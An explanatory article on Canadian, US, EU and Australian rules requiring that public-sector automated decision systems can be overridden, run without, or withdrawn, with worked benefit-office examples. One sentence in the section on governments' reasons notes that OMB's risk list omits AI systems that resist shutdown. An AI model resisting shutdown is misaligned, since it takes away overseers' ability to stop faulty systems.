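# Government rules requiring that automated decision systems can be overridden or switched off

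## What these rules require and where they came from

Public bodies use software to score benefit claims, sort visa applications and rank job candidates. An automated decision system is software that makes an official decision about a person or business, or helps an official make it, whether or not the software learns from data. Several governments let their agencies use such systems only if officials can overrule the software, run the service without it, and stop using it when it breaks the rules. Canada set such conditions for its departments in 2019. The United States set its own for federal agencies in 2024 and rewrote them in 2025.

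### Three powers in one benefits office

A housing benefit office might use software that gives each claim a score from 0 to 100 for how likely the claimant is to be ineligible. When the score passes 70, the software drafts a refusal letter, and an examiner decides whether to send it.

An examiner opens a claim with a score of 84. The software has credited the claimant with the wages of another man who has the same name and birth year. The examiner notices the mistake by checking the payslips, sets the score aside and grants the claim. An official's power to set aside or replace the system's output in a particular case is called an *override*. It fixes only that case, so if the next claimant with a common name gets the same bad match, another examiner has to notice it.

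A few weeks later the supplier's servers fail for four days, and the office can't get scores, though nobody has yet found anything wrong with them. The office goes back to its old written criteria, and examiners decide claims slowly by hand, starting with families who face eviction. The arrangements that let them do this are the *fallback*.

Then an audit finds that bad matches have led the office to refuse several hundred valid claims, and the director orders staff to stop using the scores. This is a *withdrawal*, which means ending the use of a system, for good or until it meets the rules. Withdrawal prevents new errors of the same kind, but someone still has to reopen the claims the office has already refused.

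An office can easily have one of these powers without the others. Suppose examiners can overrule any score, but the case-management program won't open a claim until it has one. The examiners then can't decide any claims when the servers fail. An office that keeps paper forms for outages has a fallback, but it has no override if its refusal letters normally go out without an examiner looking at them.

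Withdrawal is probably the easiest of the powers to hold in name only. The director may have full legal authority to switch off the scoring, but if the office let half its examiners go when the software arrived, switching it off would make claimants wait months for their rent money. The director then has a strong reason to leave a faulty system running. Alternatively, the office could manage well without the software but have no authority to end the contract, because a ministry in another city owns it.

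### From a 2017 white paper to the current rules

The Canadian rules began with a white paper published in the summer of 2017 by Michael Karlin, a civil servant at the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat. It set out seven principles for the use of AI in government. *Directive* (Mabkhout, 2026), a law article on this type of instrument, traces what followed. By October Karlin had the job of drafting a directive, and the drafting was done in the open, with experts from several countries and disciplines. This work produced the Treasury Board's Directive on Automated Decision-Making ("the Directive") and the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire whose score places a system at one of four impact levels. The Directive took effect on 1 April 2019, and departments had a year to comply.

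The Treasury Board first planned to review the text every six months. According to Mabkhout, this was too often, because the team in charge was revising almost constantly and could not consult people properly. The third review led to amendments on 25 April 2023, which Catherine Luelo, then the government's Chief Information Officer, announced in the Government of Canada's *Amendments to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2023). The amendments lengthened the review interval to two years, extended the rules to decisions about the government's own staff, such as hiring and security screening, and required departments to publish the impact assessment before launching a system rather than afterwards. Fallback was already a concern by then, and Bitar, Hall and Deshaies listed contingency planning among the challenges they examined in *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision-Making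 3rd Review*.

A fourth review led to the amendments of June 2025, which, among other changes, removed the Directive's own definition of artificial intelligence. Readers now have to look for one in a separate policy, which Mabkhout regrets because it makes the Directive less clear. The removal matters less in practice than it might seem, because the Directive also covers software that follows fixed rules. The Directive remains the reference point for departments. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide sur les responsabilités ministérielles en matière d'IA* (2026), a guide to departments' responsibilities for AI, advises them to consult it before they adopt the technology.

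The United States issued its counterpart five years after Canada. On 28 March 2024 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that issues binding instructions to federal agencies, sent them a memo titled *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), known as M-24-10. The memo rested on two statutes and an executive order by President Biden. It set minimum practices for "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" AI, which are safeguards an agency must have in place to keep using the AI. These included testing, impact assessment, human oversight and appeals.

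President Trump signed a new executive order on AI on 23 January 2025. On 3 April, a little over a year after issuing M-24-10, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) rescinded it and replaced it with M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025). The new memo's opening pages urge agencies to cut "bureaucratic bottlenecks" and buy American AI, but its appendix, which contains the actual requirements, keeps most of those from 2024. Agencies must still test AI before deployment, assess its impact, monitor it, train its operators, keep humans in a position to intervene, hear appeals, and stop using AI that does not comply. M-25-21 merges the two earlier categories into one, "high-impact AI", which covers AI whose output is a principal basis for a decision with a significant effect on rights, safety or similar interests.

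M-24-10 required agencies to offer people a convenient way to choose a human instead of the AI, where practicable, and to notify them when the use of AI led to a decision against them. The minimum practices in M-25-21 include neither duty. M-25-21 also dropped the separate checks for unequal results across demographic groups, though an agency's impact assessment must still address unlawful discrimination.

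OMB probably replaced the memo instead of cancelling it partly because Congress required it to issue one. In M-25-21, OMB notes that this requirement comes from the AI in Government Act of 2020. A new administration could change the memo's contents, but it could not leave agencies without guidance.

These texts do not cover the three powers equally. The 2023 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires departments to allow for human intervention where appropriate (override) and, for higher-impact systems, to plan for times when the system is unavailable (fallback). OMB put more weight on override and withdrawal. The phrase "fallback and escalation system" in OMB's M-24-10 can mislead, because OMB used it to mean a route to a human for someone who contests a decision. In the benefits office, that would be a way to get an override,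 but it would not help when the servers fail.

### Internal instructions and a European statute

The Directive and the memos are instructions from the centre of government to the rest of it, not laws passed by a legislature. In that respect they are more like an employer's staff rules than a statute.

In Canada, the Treasury Board, a committee of cabinet, issued the Directive under the Financial Administration Act, and departments must obey it. As Mabkhout points out, departments also need the Board's approval to fund their operations, so the Board has strong leverage if it chooses to use it. But the Directive binds only the federal government. It gives a refused claimant no right to enforce in court, although the claimant can still challenge the decision itself under ordinary administrative law. In a footnote to M-25-21, OMB likewise says that the memo governs agencies' own use of AI and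 creates no rights or obligations for the public.

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat does the committee's staff work. Its Office of the Chief Information Officer maintains the impact questionnaire and oversees departments' compliance, according to the Government of Canada's official page on the questionnaire, *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*. Within a department, the assistant deputy minister whose program uses a system is normally responsible for it. The duty to arrange overrides and fallbacks therefore falls to a senior manager of the service itself, who will hear about any backlog of claims.

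OMB has a similar central role in Washington. It writes the instructions, collects each agency's yearly list of AI uses, and chairs a council of the agencies' Chief AI Officers. Each officer oversees their agency's use of AI and may waive minimum practices for a particular system. The agency's head can give the title to someone who already holds another post, such as chief information officer, if that person has significant expertise in AI.

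In both memos, OMB asked these officers to promote AI within the agency and to make sure the agency manages the risks. These tasks can conflict, because an officer whose success depends on wider adoption may be slow to recommend withdrawing a system. Giving both tasks to one person also has an advantage, since an officer who knows every AI project in the agency is well placed to notice the bad ones. OMB shifted the balance toward promotion in 2025, when it described the officer as someone who would "champion" the agency's AI goals. The 2024 list of duties had included setting up controls to keep the agency from using non-compliant AI, while the 2025 list refers more generally to overseeing compliance.

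Internal instructions are practical because a government can write and revise them quickly, without a vote in the legislature. Mabkhout notes that administrations sometimes try out a rule as a directive before turning it into a regulation. But the next government can rewrite these instructions just as quickly, as happened with M-24-10.

The main comparable statute is the European Union's AI Act of 2024. As an EU regulation, it applies directly in every member state, and it binds private companies as well as public bodies. Its rules on human oversight of the systems it classes as high-risk include the ability to disregard or reverse an output and to halt the system. According to Privacy Laws & Business' *EU AI Act and GDPR* (2025), an EU data-protection directive from the 1990s already regulated decisions made without human involvement, and the General Data Protection Regulation later widened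 the protection.

Canada's attempt at a general AI law, the proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, lapsed when Parliament dissolved before the 2025 election, according to the Chambers legal guide *Doing Business In* (2026). The privacy bill that followed in June 2026 deliberately leaves AI out, though it would impose some duties on those who use automated decision systems. For the federal government's own systems, the Directive is still the main rule.

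### The reasons the governments give

The Canadian reasons come from administrative law, which governs how officials must treat people when making decisions about them. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision Making*, a background page for civil servants, lists transparency, accountability, legality and procedural fairness as principles that automated decisions must respect. Under procedural fairness, the more a decision matters to someone, the more care the law requires in reaching it. This helps to explain why the Directive requires more human involvement as a system's impact level rises. The Secretariat also gives a managerial aim, which is to make decisions more efficient, accurate and consistent.

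Another legal argument for overrides, though the government does not put it in quite these terms, is that an official given discretion by Parliament must actually use it. Canadian courts step in when an administration applies an internal directive so rigidly that no discretion remains, and some of the scholars whom Mabkhout cites fear that software can cause the same defect by steering officials towards particular results. An examiner who sends every refusal letter the software drafts may be deciding unlawfully even if nobody has forbidden an override. This argument applies only where the law leaves room for judgment, which a fixed age limit of 18, for example, does not.

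In 2024 OMB said its main reason for the rules was to protect the public's rights and safety. It was concerned about the effects of agencies relying on AI outputs, even when a human formally makes the decision, and it warned of automation bias, people's tendency to favour a machine's suggestion and overlook evidence against it. It also said that an agency should not use AI whose benefits do not meaningfully outweigh its risks, which makes withdrawal the ordinary consequence of a bad result. OMB's case for keeping a human alternative was about access. It thought the alternative most important where people reasonably expect one or would be cut off from a service without it.

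In 2025, OMB put public trust and speed first in its reasons for the rules. It presented good governance as a way to adopt AI faster, and wrote that rapid innovation must not come "at the expense of the American people". This could be read as a weaker commitment than the 2024 one. But the argument might last longer inside an agency under pressure to adopt AI, because it gives AI enthusiasts their own reason to want a way to stop a system that goes wrong.

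M-25-21 also lists factors that can create or worsen risk, including inaccurate, unreliable or discriminatory outputs, the use of AI for tasks it is not suited to, and deliberate manipulation by outsiders. OMB was writing about faulty tools and the officials who rely on them, and the list does not include systems that resist shutdown, a long-standing concern in AI safety research.

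## Deciding whether a system is covered

A department must arrange overrides and fallbacks only for systems that the rules cover, so it first has to work out whether they cover its software. Canada's Directive covers software that contributes to an official decision at any stage. The US minimum practices apply only to AI whose output is a principal basis for a decision, and critics think this leaves out too much.

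### The Canadian test

The Directive is about administrative decisions. In its 2023 text, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat defined these as decisions that an authorized official makes under an Act of Parliament or the Crown's own powers, and that affect someone's legal rights, privileges or interests. Examples include granting a benefit and appointing someone to a public service job. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, dated June 2025, also counts opening an investigation into a person's conduct. This matters for fraud tools because an investigation usually comes before any refusal.

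The Directive covers software that helps an officer make a decision, even if it only provides a score, a recommendation or a summary of the file. A department therefore can't avoid the Directive by having an officer sign every letter. A chatbot that advises officers on how to handle a case is covered, but one that sends members of the public to the right web page isn't.

The software must also assist or replace human judgment, a requirement that is harder to apply. A program that enforces an age limit taken straight from a regulation is out of scope, because applying the limit never required judgment. But a program that sorts claims by rules of thumb that experienced officers wrote down is in scope, because it applies their judgment for them. Two programs with almost identical code could therefore be classified differently if one's rules came from a statute and the other's from a manager.

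A system is covered only if it is in use on real clients. This includes pilots whose outputs contribute to decisions about even a few people, but not experiments on sample data. The directive's 2023 text applied to "any system, tool, or statistical model" outside a test environment. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), a draft of the 2025 amendments, proposed replacing this phrase with "automated decision system" and explicitly excluding pure research. The June 2025 guide has the same exclusion. In practice, the scope has probably changed little, because the definition of an automated decision system was already very broad.

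The Directive applies to systems that a department developed or bought after 1 April 2020, and to earlier ones only once the department significantly modifies them. Significant modifications include using the system for another service or a new group of clients, and upgrading its analytical abilities. They don't include security patches, routine maintenance, a move to cloud hosting, or retraining a model if its abilities stay much the same. A department could thus run a scoring program from 2015 indefinitely without assessing it, as long as it doesn't significantly modify the program. That gives managers a small reason to leave old software alone, which is unfortunate because old software is often the least well documented.

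The Directive binds about 97 federal institutions. The largest gap is probably the Canada Revenue Agency, which its founding statute exempts. National security systems are also exempt, though the Government of Canada advises departments that use them for administrative decisions to follow as much of the Directive as they safely can.

### From answers to an impact level

Once a department knows the Directive applies, it fills in the Algorithmic Impact Assessment. The current version, which the Government of Canada describes on a page dated October 2025, has 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation, the steps the department has taken to control the risk. The answers to the risk questions add up to a raw impact score of at most 169 points.

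| Risk area | Questions | Maximum points |
|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 |
| System | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 |
| Decision | 1 | 8 |
| Impact | 20 | 52 |
| Data | 16 | 55 |

The questions about data can add slightly more to the score than the questions about the decision's effects on people. A system that uses a lot of sensitive personal information can therefore score fairly high even if its decisions are minor and easy to reverse.

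The mitigation questions are worth up to 75 points. If a department earns at least 80% of these, which is 60 points, it may deduct 15% from its raw score. Otherwise the raw score stands. The result, as a percentage of the maximum, determines the level:

- Level I (little or no impact): up to 25%, or about 42 points
- Level II (moderate impact): 26% to 50%, or up to about 84 points
- Level III (high impact): 51% to 75%, or up to about 126 points
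- Level IV (very high impact): 76% and above

A project with a raw score of 95, or 56% of the maximum, lands in Level III if it has 59 mitigation points. With 60 points, a deduction lowers its score to about 81, or 48%, and it lands in Level II. Under the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's 2023 text, a Level III system must have a human make the final decision, and the department must plan for outages. Neither duty applies at Level II, so a single mitigation point can determine whether a system may refuse people without an officer. The deduction also makes Level IV hard to reach, because a department with good mitigation answers needs about 150 of the 169 raw points to get there.

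The department fills in the questionnaire at the start of the design phase and again just before launch, when it publishes the result. Only a new assessment can change a system's level, so adding the safeguards that the level requires doesn't lower it by itself.

Departments are instructed to choose the option with the lowest score when they don't know the answer to a question. This is cautious for mitigation questions, because a department gets no credit for a safeguard it can't confirm. It is not cautious for risk questions, where a team that knows little about its supplier's model could get a lower impact score than a team that has studied the model closely.

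Peer reviewers are supposed to catch such mistakes. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* (2025) tells them to check the answers against the evidence first, and to go no further until the department has dealt with any discrepancies. But peer review is required only at Level II and above, so if a department underestimates the risks so much that its system is rated Level I, no outside expert has to look at the answers, although anyone can read the published result.

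Benefit systems are sometimes rated Level I. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a machine-learning tool used in the workload of Employment Insurance, the federal unemployment benefit, lists a raw score of 30 and a mitigation score of 29. The department got no deduction for mitigation, but 30 points was already Level I. Although the assessment used an earlier version of the questionnaire, 30 points would also be Level I on the current scale.

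### The US test and its change of wording

The US test begins with the technology. In M-25-21, the Office of Management and Budget excludes software that only follows rules written by humans, even if there are 4,000 of them, and software that only repeats a recorded procedure. The memo treats no system as too simple to count as AI, so a statistical model with five variables qualifies if it learned its weights from data. If a program combines AI with hand-written rules, the memo applies to the part that relies on AI.

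The next step is to look at what the AI does. In 2024 the question was whether it would "control or significantly influence" the outcome, according to *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), a study by Brookings, a Washington think tank. Since 2025 the question has been whether the output is "a principal basis" for a decision or action with a "legal, material, binding, or significant effect" on one of six kinds of interest, including civil rights, access to government services, and health and safety. The new wording is narrower, because an output can influence a decision without being a principal basis for it. But it may be less narrow than some officials assume. OMB wrote "a principal basis", which allows a decision to have more than one, while Brookings writes "the principal basis" when describing the test and agencies' reasons for dropping the label.

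To help agencies apply the definition, OMB lists fifteen groups of purposes for which it presumes AI to be high-impact. They include traffic control, medical diagnosis, identifying criminal suspects, assessing the risk posed by visa applicants, and hiring federal staff. One group covers government benefits, including decisions on applications, checks on whether people still qualify, and fraud detection.

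An agency can rebut the presumption. An official explains in writing to the Chief AI Officer why the particular use doesn't meet the definition, and the agency publishes a summary. The Chief AI Officer can reverse this finding at any time and must give it to OMB on request. Human oversight alone doesn't rebut the presumption, because OMB states that AI can be high-impact with or without it. But OMB also notes that AI can be part of a listed process without being a principal basis for the decision, which gives agencies an obvious argument.

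The list also has a drafting problem. OMB introduces it as a list of purposes for which AI "that serves as a principal basis" is presumed to be high-impact. Read literally, the presumption applies only after an official has decided the main question, whether the AI is a principal basis. An official who thinks it isn't could conclude that there is no presumption to rebut in writing. The more sensible reading is that any AI used for a listed purpose needs either the safeguards or a written explanation, which fits OMB's instructions on written determinations.

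### How agencies applied the new wording

Brookings compared the AI inventories that agencies published under the two memos. In 2024, agencies flagged 351 uses as rights-impacting or safety-impacting, which was 16.5% of the total. In 2025 they flagged 445 as high-impact, or 12.3%. (The figure of 227 that some accounts give for 2024 comes from an earlier, partial count.)

The fall in the percentage is weak evidence that agencies became more lenient, because the total grew so much. According to *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*, an article from the federal technology news site FedScoop, NASA went from 18 listed uses to 425, mainly because it began to include research projects. Only one of NASA's uses is high-impact. Without NASA, the 2025 share would be about 14%, so NASA's reporting accounts for more than a third of the drop.

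Following the same uses from one year to the next is more informative. Brookings could match just over 1,000 by agency and name. Of these, 175 that were flagged in 2024 kept a high-impact label in 2025, 32 lost it, and 8 others gained it for the first time. The 32 included nine law-enforcement uses at the Department of Justice. One of the downgraded uses was software that helps FBI field offices decide which threats to look at first. The 8 included tools for health care billing and diagnosis. Agencies justified more than half of the downgrades by saying that the AI was not the principal basis for a decision.

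Most labels stayed the same after the change. Those that did change mostly moved in the same direction, usually because of the new wording. The matched uses include only 207 of the 351 that agencies flagged in 2024. Agencies may have retired or renamed the others, and these figures don't show how those would have been labeled. Some labels also changed after the inventories first appeared, around a compliance deadline in April 2026.

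FedScoop counted 110 uses in the inventories that agencies presumed to be high-impact but then judged not to be, about one for every four they labelled high-impact. Valerie Wirtschafter, the Brookings fellow who analysed the inventories, told FedScoop that many of these agencies relied on the phrase "principal basis", which she called "extremely narrow as a definition". NASA, which had three such cases, said it had reviewed them thoroughly and found that they did not meet the criteria.

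Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist at Haverford College, objects that it "can be really hard to tell" whether AI was a principal basis for a decision, because most consequential AI in government informs a person, who then decides. She thinks this will confuse some officials and give others a loophole, and that it would be easier to ask whether the AI is part of the decision-making process, which is close to Canada's test. Friedler worked on the Biden administration's AI policies and might be expected to prefer the older wording, but the difficulty she describes is real, because an official often can't say how much a score of 84 affected their reading of a file.

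### The 2026 memo on federal hiring

The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets hiring policy for federal agencies, made the most detailed attempt to explain "principal basis". In a memo dated 27 August 2026, *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process*, OPM director Scott Kupor advised agencies that many common uses of AI in hiring are generally not high-impact, even though hiring is on OMB's list. OPM consulted OMB on the memo, but the views in it are not official OMB findings, and each agency still has to make its own findings.

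OPM argues that whether an AI tool is high-impact depends on where the reasons for a decision come from. Suppose a tool summarizes an applicant's résumé and suggests that she lacks a required year of experience. If the official reads the application, checks it against the requirement and reaches the same conclusion, the decision rests on the application, and the summary only made the work faster. OPM adds that human oversight alone does not exempt a tool. If officials in practice approve the AI's suggestions without looking at the underlying record, the tool is high-impact regardless of the written procedure.

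OPM does not usually treat drafting a job announcement with AI as high-impact if someone properly reviews the draft. It doesn't treat analysing completed hiring rounds as high-impact either, because no pending application depends on the analysis. Scoring and ranking applicants can also fall outside the category, but only if an official can trace each score to the applicant's own answers and the agency's scoring plan. If the AI is the only scorer and nobody can review how it reached the score, OPM thinks the output is probably a principal basis for the decision even if a human certifies it.

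OPM's account of what it means to base a decision on something is reasonable, and it is stricter than just saying that a human makes the final decision. But it makes a tool's high-impact status depend on how officials behave when they are busy. An official with 300 applications may begin by reading each one and end by reading only the summaries. On OPM's account, the tool would become high-impact at some point in between, even though the software hadn't changed. OPM does tell agencies to revisit their finding if tests or audits show that the review isn't working. But once an agency has decided that a tool is not high-impact, M-25-21 no longer requires the agency to monitor it, so the agency may not notice that the review has stopped working.

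OPM's reasoning is also in some tension with the memo's purpose, which is to speed up hiring. In a post about the memo, *Hey Siri Hire a Federal Employee*, OPM complains that federal hiring takes 87 days on average; the target is 80. The AI saves officials less time if they read every application in full, as OPM's reasoning requires. It would save the most time if they skipped that reading, but that would make the tool high-impact.

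In FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026), Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, welcomed the clear instructions but worried that a tool could have "a really significant impact on an outcome" and still not be covered by the safeguards. His main example was AI that evaluates individual applicants.

### Whether the test should be narrow or broad

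The main argument for a narrow test is that compliance takes a lot of money and staff time. The US minimum practices include testing before launch, an impact assessment with an independent reviewer, monitoring, staff training and a route for appeals. Doing all this for a tool that checks whether an applicant forgot to attach a form would be wasteful. Small agencies would find it especially hard. Eleven agencies with fewer than 1,000 employees reported AI uses in 2025, about five each, and few are likely to have staff to spare for assessments. Reviewers' time is also limited, so assessing more minor tools leaves them less time for the dangerous ones.

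OPM thinks caution has already done harm. Its chief information officer, Adam Starr, wrote that agencies were too often treating any use of AI in hiring as high-impact, according to FedScoop. If they avoided useful tools as a result, applicants and taxpayers were worse off too. However, OPM and Anex-Ries both point out that the high-impact label doesn't prohibit a system's use. An agency can use high-impact AI if it puts the safeguards in place or, in limited circumstances, obtains a waiver.

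The argument for a broad test is that an agency often learns how much its staff rely on a tool only by testing and monitoring it. Under a narrow test, the agency has to estimate that reliance first, and the estimate determines whether the testing is required. The officials making the estimate may also want to launch the tool quickly. Under a broad test, a tool is covered if it is part of the decision process, which an outsider can check from a description of the workflow.

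Canada avoids part of this dilemma by using a broad test for coverage and varying the duties by impact level. A minor tool is covered, but at Level I it needs no peer review or plan for outages. The US practices tend to apply in full or not at all, so OMB's choice of threshold matters much more.

A tool that has only a minor influence on a decision gets a light check in Canada and may get none in the United States. But even for a Level I project, Canadian departments must go through 106 questions twice and publish the answers, and the process relies on them to score themselves honestly.

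### One fraud tool under both tests

Suppose a federal benefits agency uses a model trained on past fraud cases to score each new claim from 0 to 100. When a claim scores above 90, as about one in 50 does, the agency holds the payment and sends the file to a caseworker, who asks the claimant for bank statements and then decides whether to pay.

In Canada, the tool is clearly covered, even though the caseworker makes the decision. The Government of Canada lists estimating the probability of fraud in a financial transaction among the activities in scope, along with giving officers a score about a client. The department has to complete the questionnaire. If the raw score came to 70, or 41%, the tool would be at Level II, and an outside expert would review it before launch.

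In the United States, fraud detection in government services is on OMB's list, so the tool is presumed to be high-impact. The agency might then argue that the caseworker refuses a claim only when the bank statements show undeclared income, so the statements are the basis for the refusal. On OPM's reasoning about hiring, this would be a good argument if the caseworkers do read the statements.

But the agency also acts before the refusal, by holding the payment. A claimant with a score of 93 may wait four weeks for money that a neighbour with a score of 40 receives in one, only because of the score. The model is surely a principal basis for the hold, and four weeks without income is a material effect. OPM takes a similar view in hiring, where it treats delaying a final job offer as affecting a person's access to employment. Whether the US rules cover the system therefore depends on whether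 the agency examines the hold or only the final decision. This would have mattered less under the 2024 wording, because it would be hard to argue that a score that determines which claims get a closer look lacks significant influence.

The answers also change with the design of the tool:

| Version of the tool | Directive | M-25-21 |
|---|---|---|
| Learned model; payment continues while the caseworker checks the file independently | In scope | Presumed high-impact, but the agency could probably rebut this |
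| Learned model; caseworkers usually accept the flag without checking | In scope | High-impact |
| Forty warning signs that investigators wrote down as fixed rules | In scope | Not AI, so outside the memo |
| Automatic check of a legal age limit | Out of scope | Not AI, so outside the memo |

The two tests differ most on a program built from the investigators' forty rules. It could hold as many payments as the learned model and make as many mistakes. For example, a rule that flags any two claims sharing a bank account would catch married couples as well as some fraudsters. A Canadian department would have to assess the program before using it, while a US agency could launch it without following any of the memo's minimum practices.

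## Letting officials overrule individual decisions

An organization that uses a system covered by the rules must give people some way to intervene in the system's decisions. Canada ties this duty to the system's impact level, the US budget office states it in a few sentences, and the European Union lists controls that the software must have. All three let managers decide how much time an official gets for each case.

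### Canada's requirement at each impact level

The Directive has a general requirement to allow for human intervention, and a table lists the specific duties at each impact level. In the 2023 text, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat required a human to make the final decision only at Levels III and IV, where the department also had to build in specific points for human intervention.

Requiring a human to make a decision is not quite the same as giving officials the power to override one. At Level III, the officer makes the decision and so can, at least in principle, disregard the software's recommendation. At Level II, the software could refuse a client on its own, and nothing in the 2023 table required that an official be able to overturn the refusal. The client would have to use whatever appeal or review the program already offered.

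The Secretariat tried to close this gap in its fourth review. In the November 2024 draft, the Government of Canada proposed that people take part in quality assurance at Levels I and II and "can override decisions made by the system". At Levels III and IV, people would also check outputs for accuracy and could override assessments, such as scores, as well as decisions. According to the slides in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), the change was meant to make clear that humans still have a role when the system makes the decision. In the slides, staff would also be notified when the system produced undesirable outputs, but the draft text did not include this. Without an alert, the power to override at Level I or II may have little effect, because nobody is reading the individual cases.

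The draft would also have required departments to record every override, complaint and unexpected impact, and to use these records to find and fix faults. In the benefits office, an examiner who corrected a bad wage match would leave a record, and after ten such records a manager might see that the matching was faulty. At Level II and above, a department would also have had to explain to each client it refused how officers had used the system's output, which would be hard to do honestly if an officer had only clicked "accept".

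The Treasury Board changed parts of this draft before it adopted the amendments in June 2025. For example, section numbers in the Government of Canada's October 2025 instructions for the impact questionnaire don't match the draft, so the draft is better evidence of what the Secretariat wanted than of the exact wording now in force. The same instructions confirm that the amended Directive still requires more human involvement at higher impact levels. According to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's guide, departments also give peer reviewers a description of the points at which a person can intervene, so an outsider can at least check that these points exist.

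*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a legal study that relies on the Directive's 2023 text, suggests that the Directive could also cover AI agents that delegate tasks or carry out transactions, since they too assist or replace human judgment. If so, an agent at Level III could gather documents and draft a decision, but a person would have to make it.

### Oversight, fail-safes and appeals in the US memo

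The Office of Management and Budget's memo M-25-21 requires agencies to ensure "human oversight, intervention, and accountability" suitable for each high-impact use, but it doesn't specify who must be able to intervene or when. An agency could have an examiner approve every refusal, or perhaps argue that having a supervisor look at a weekly sample is enough. Some freedom is sensible because a tool that reads X-rays and one that screens loan applications need different kinds of oversight, but it also allows an agency to choose the cheapest kind.

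OMB also requires the AI to have an appropriate fail-safe, meaning a mechanism that limits serious harm when the AI goes wrong. This applies only "when practicable and consistent with existing agency practices". Under the second condition, an agency that has never had a fail-safe could argue that adding one would be inconsistent with its practices.

The 2024 memo, M-24-10, required agencies to identify the decisions that AI must not take without additional human oversight, and to provide a fail-safe where a person couldn't practicably intervene straight away. M-25-21 requires a fail-safe only where the fail-safe itself is practicable. An agency that finds one impracticable has no specific duty to provide something else, although the general duty of human oversight still applies.

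A footnote in M-25-21 fits the older wording better than the new. In OMB's example, a safety mechanism must act immediately to prevent harm, so requiring a person to approve its activation would not be practicable. The example shows why an agency might have to do without human approval, but it doesn't help an official decide when a fail-safe would be impracticable.

OMB does not define "fail-safe." For a tool that holds suspicious benefit payments, a fail-safe might release any payment that no examiner has looked at within five days. It might instead stop the tool from holding more than 200 payments a day, so that a faulty update couldn't stop payments to a whole city overnight. Unlike an override, neither requires anyone to notice that a particular output is wrong. Because the term is so broad, two agencies that report a fail-safe in their AI inventories may mean quite different things.

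Agencies must also give people affected by AI-enabled decisions access to a timely human review and a chance to appeal, "when appropriate". They can adapt an existing appeals process. The official who hears an appeal is often in a better position than the first examiner, because the claimant has had a chance to explain what went wrong. But some people won't appeal, and some who do won't know to question the software, because M-25-21 doesn't require agencies to tell people that AI contributed to a refusal.

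### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the AI Act is more specific. It applies to high-risk systems, which include those that public authorities use to decide who qualifies for essential benefits. The supplier must design such a system so that the people overseeing it can, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for faults
- stay aware of their own tendency to rely on it too much
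- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it in a particular case, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it to a safe halt

The Canadian and US rules place their duties on the government body that uses the software. Article 14 applies first to the supplier, which helps because an authority can't easily add an override to a finished product. If the supplier hasn't provided a way to record a decision that differs from the score, the authority may have to pay for a new version or work around the program.

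The stop button also lets an official limit damage quickly. If a clerk notices one afternoon that the software is sending refusal letters to people who never applied, the clerk can halt it before the evening batch goes out.

For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other bodily features, Article 14 also requires at least two competent people to separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum where lawmakers consider it disproportionate. The exception therefore covers many of the cases where a wrong match would do the most harm.

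The Act also requires the body that uses a high-risk system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The law firm DLA Piper points out that this draws attention to the user's working environment as well as the supplier's design. Some users must also describe their oversight arrangements in an assessment of the system's effects on fundamental rights.

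*Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* (2024) argues that EU law does not specify clearly enough how good human oversight must be. An agency could appoint a trained overseer with full authority and a working override, then give that person 300 cases a day. Article 14 of the AI Act does not set a minimum time per case or the share of errors that an overseer should be able to catch.

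There is also little experience with Article 14 so far. The duties for most high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but on 29 June the Council of the EU adopted amendments that postpone them, as Shumaker's *Council Gives Final Green Light to the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) describes.

The General Data Protection Regulation restricts significant decisions based "solely" on automated processing. According to *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a document from the Dutch data-protection regulator, a decision is no longer solely automated if a person intervenes in a meaningful way. Organisations therefore have an incentive to add a person to the process to avoid the restriction. That person may pay little attention to the decisions, so regulators have to judge whether the intervention is meaningful.

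Britain has kept this test but relaxed its consequences. As Erskine-Fox explains in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, new provisions that took effect on 5 February 2026 replaced a general ban with a more permissive system of safeguards. *Meaningful human involvement*, guidance from the ICO, the British regulator, still requires the person's part to be active and more than token. For public bodies, *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report by London's local-government technology office, LOTI, and a law firm, adds that human review should be "timely, meaningful, and competent".

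### A legal power to replace a computer's decision

Officials may be technically able to change an automated decision but lack the legal power to do so. Once an agency has validly made a decision and told the person about it, officials often can't simply replace it, even if they can see that it was wrong. This is a particular problem when the software makes the decision itself, because no official has looked at the case before the decision becomes final.

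Section 495A of Australia's Migration Act 1958 lets the minister arrange for a computer program to make certain decisions, which the law treats as the minister's own. Section 495B lets the minister replace a decision made by the program with a different one, but only in certain cases and only if the new decision is more favourable to the applicant.

Suppose the program refuses a visa because it misreads an expiry date. The minister may be able to use section 495B to grant the visa without making the applicant start again. If the program misreads the date and grants a visa it should have refused, the minister can't use section 495B to take it back. The government would need a separate power to cancel the visa. This makes some mistakes harder to correct, but protects people who have already moved or taken a job because of the program's decision.

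A statute gives the official stronger legal authority than the Directive or M-25-21 does. But officials can use the Australian power only after the program has made a decision, so someone has to find the mistake first. The power also doesn't require agencies to look for mistakes.

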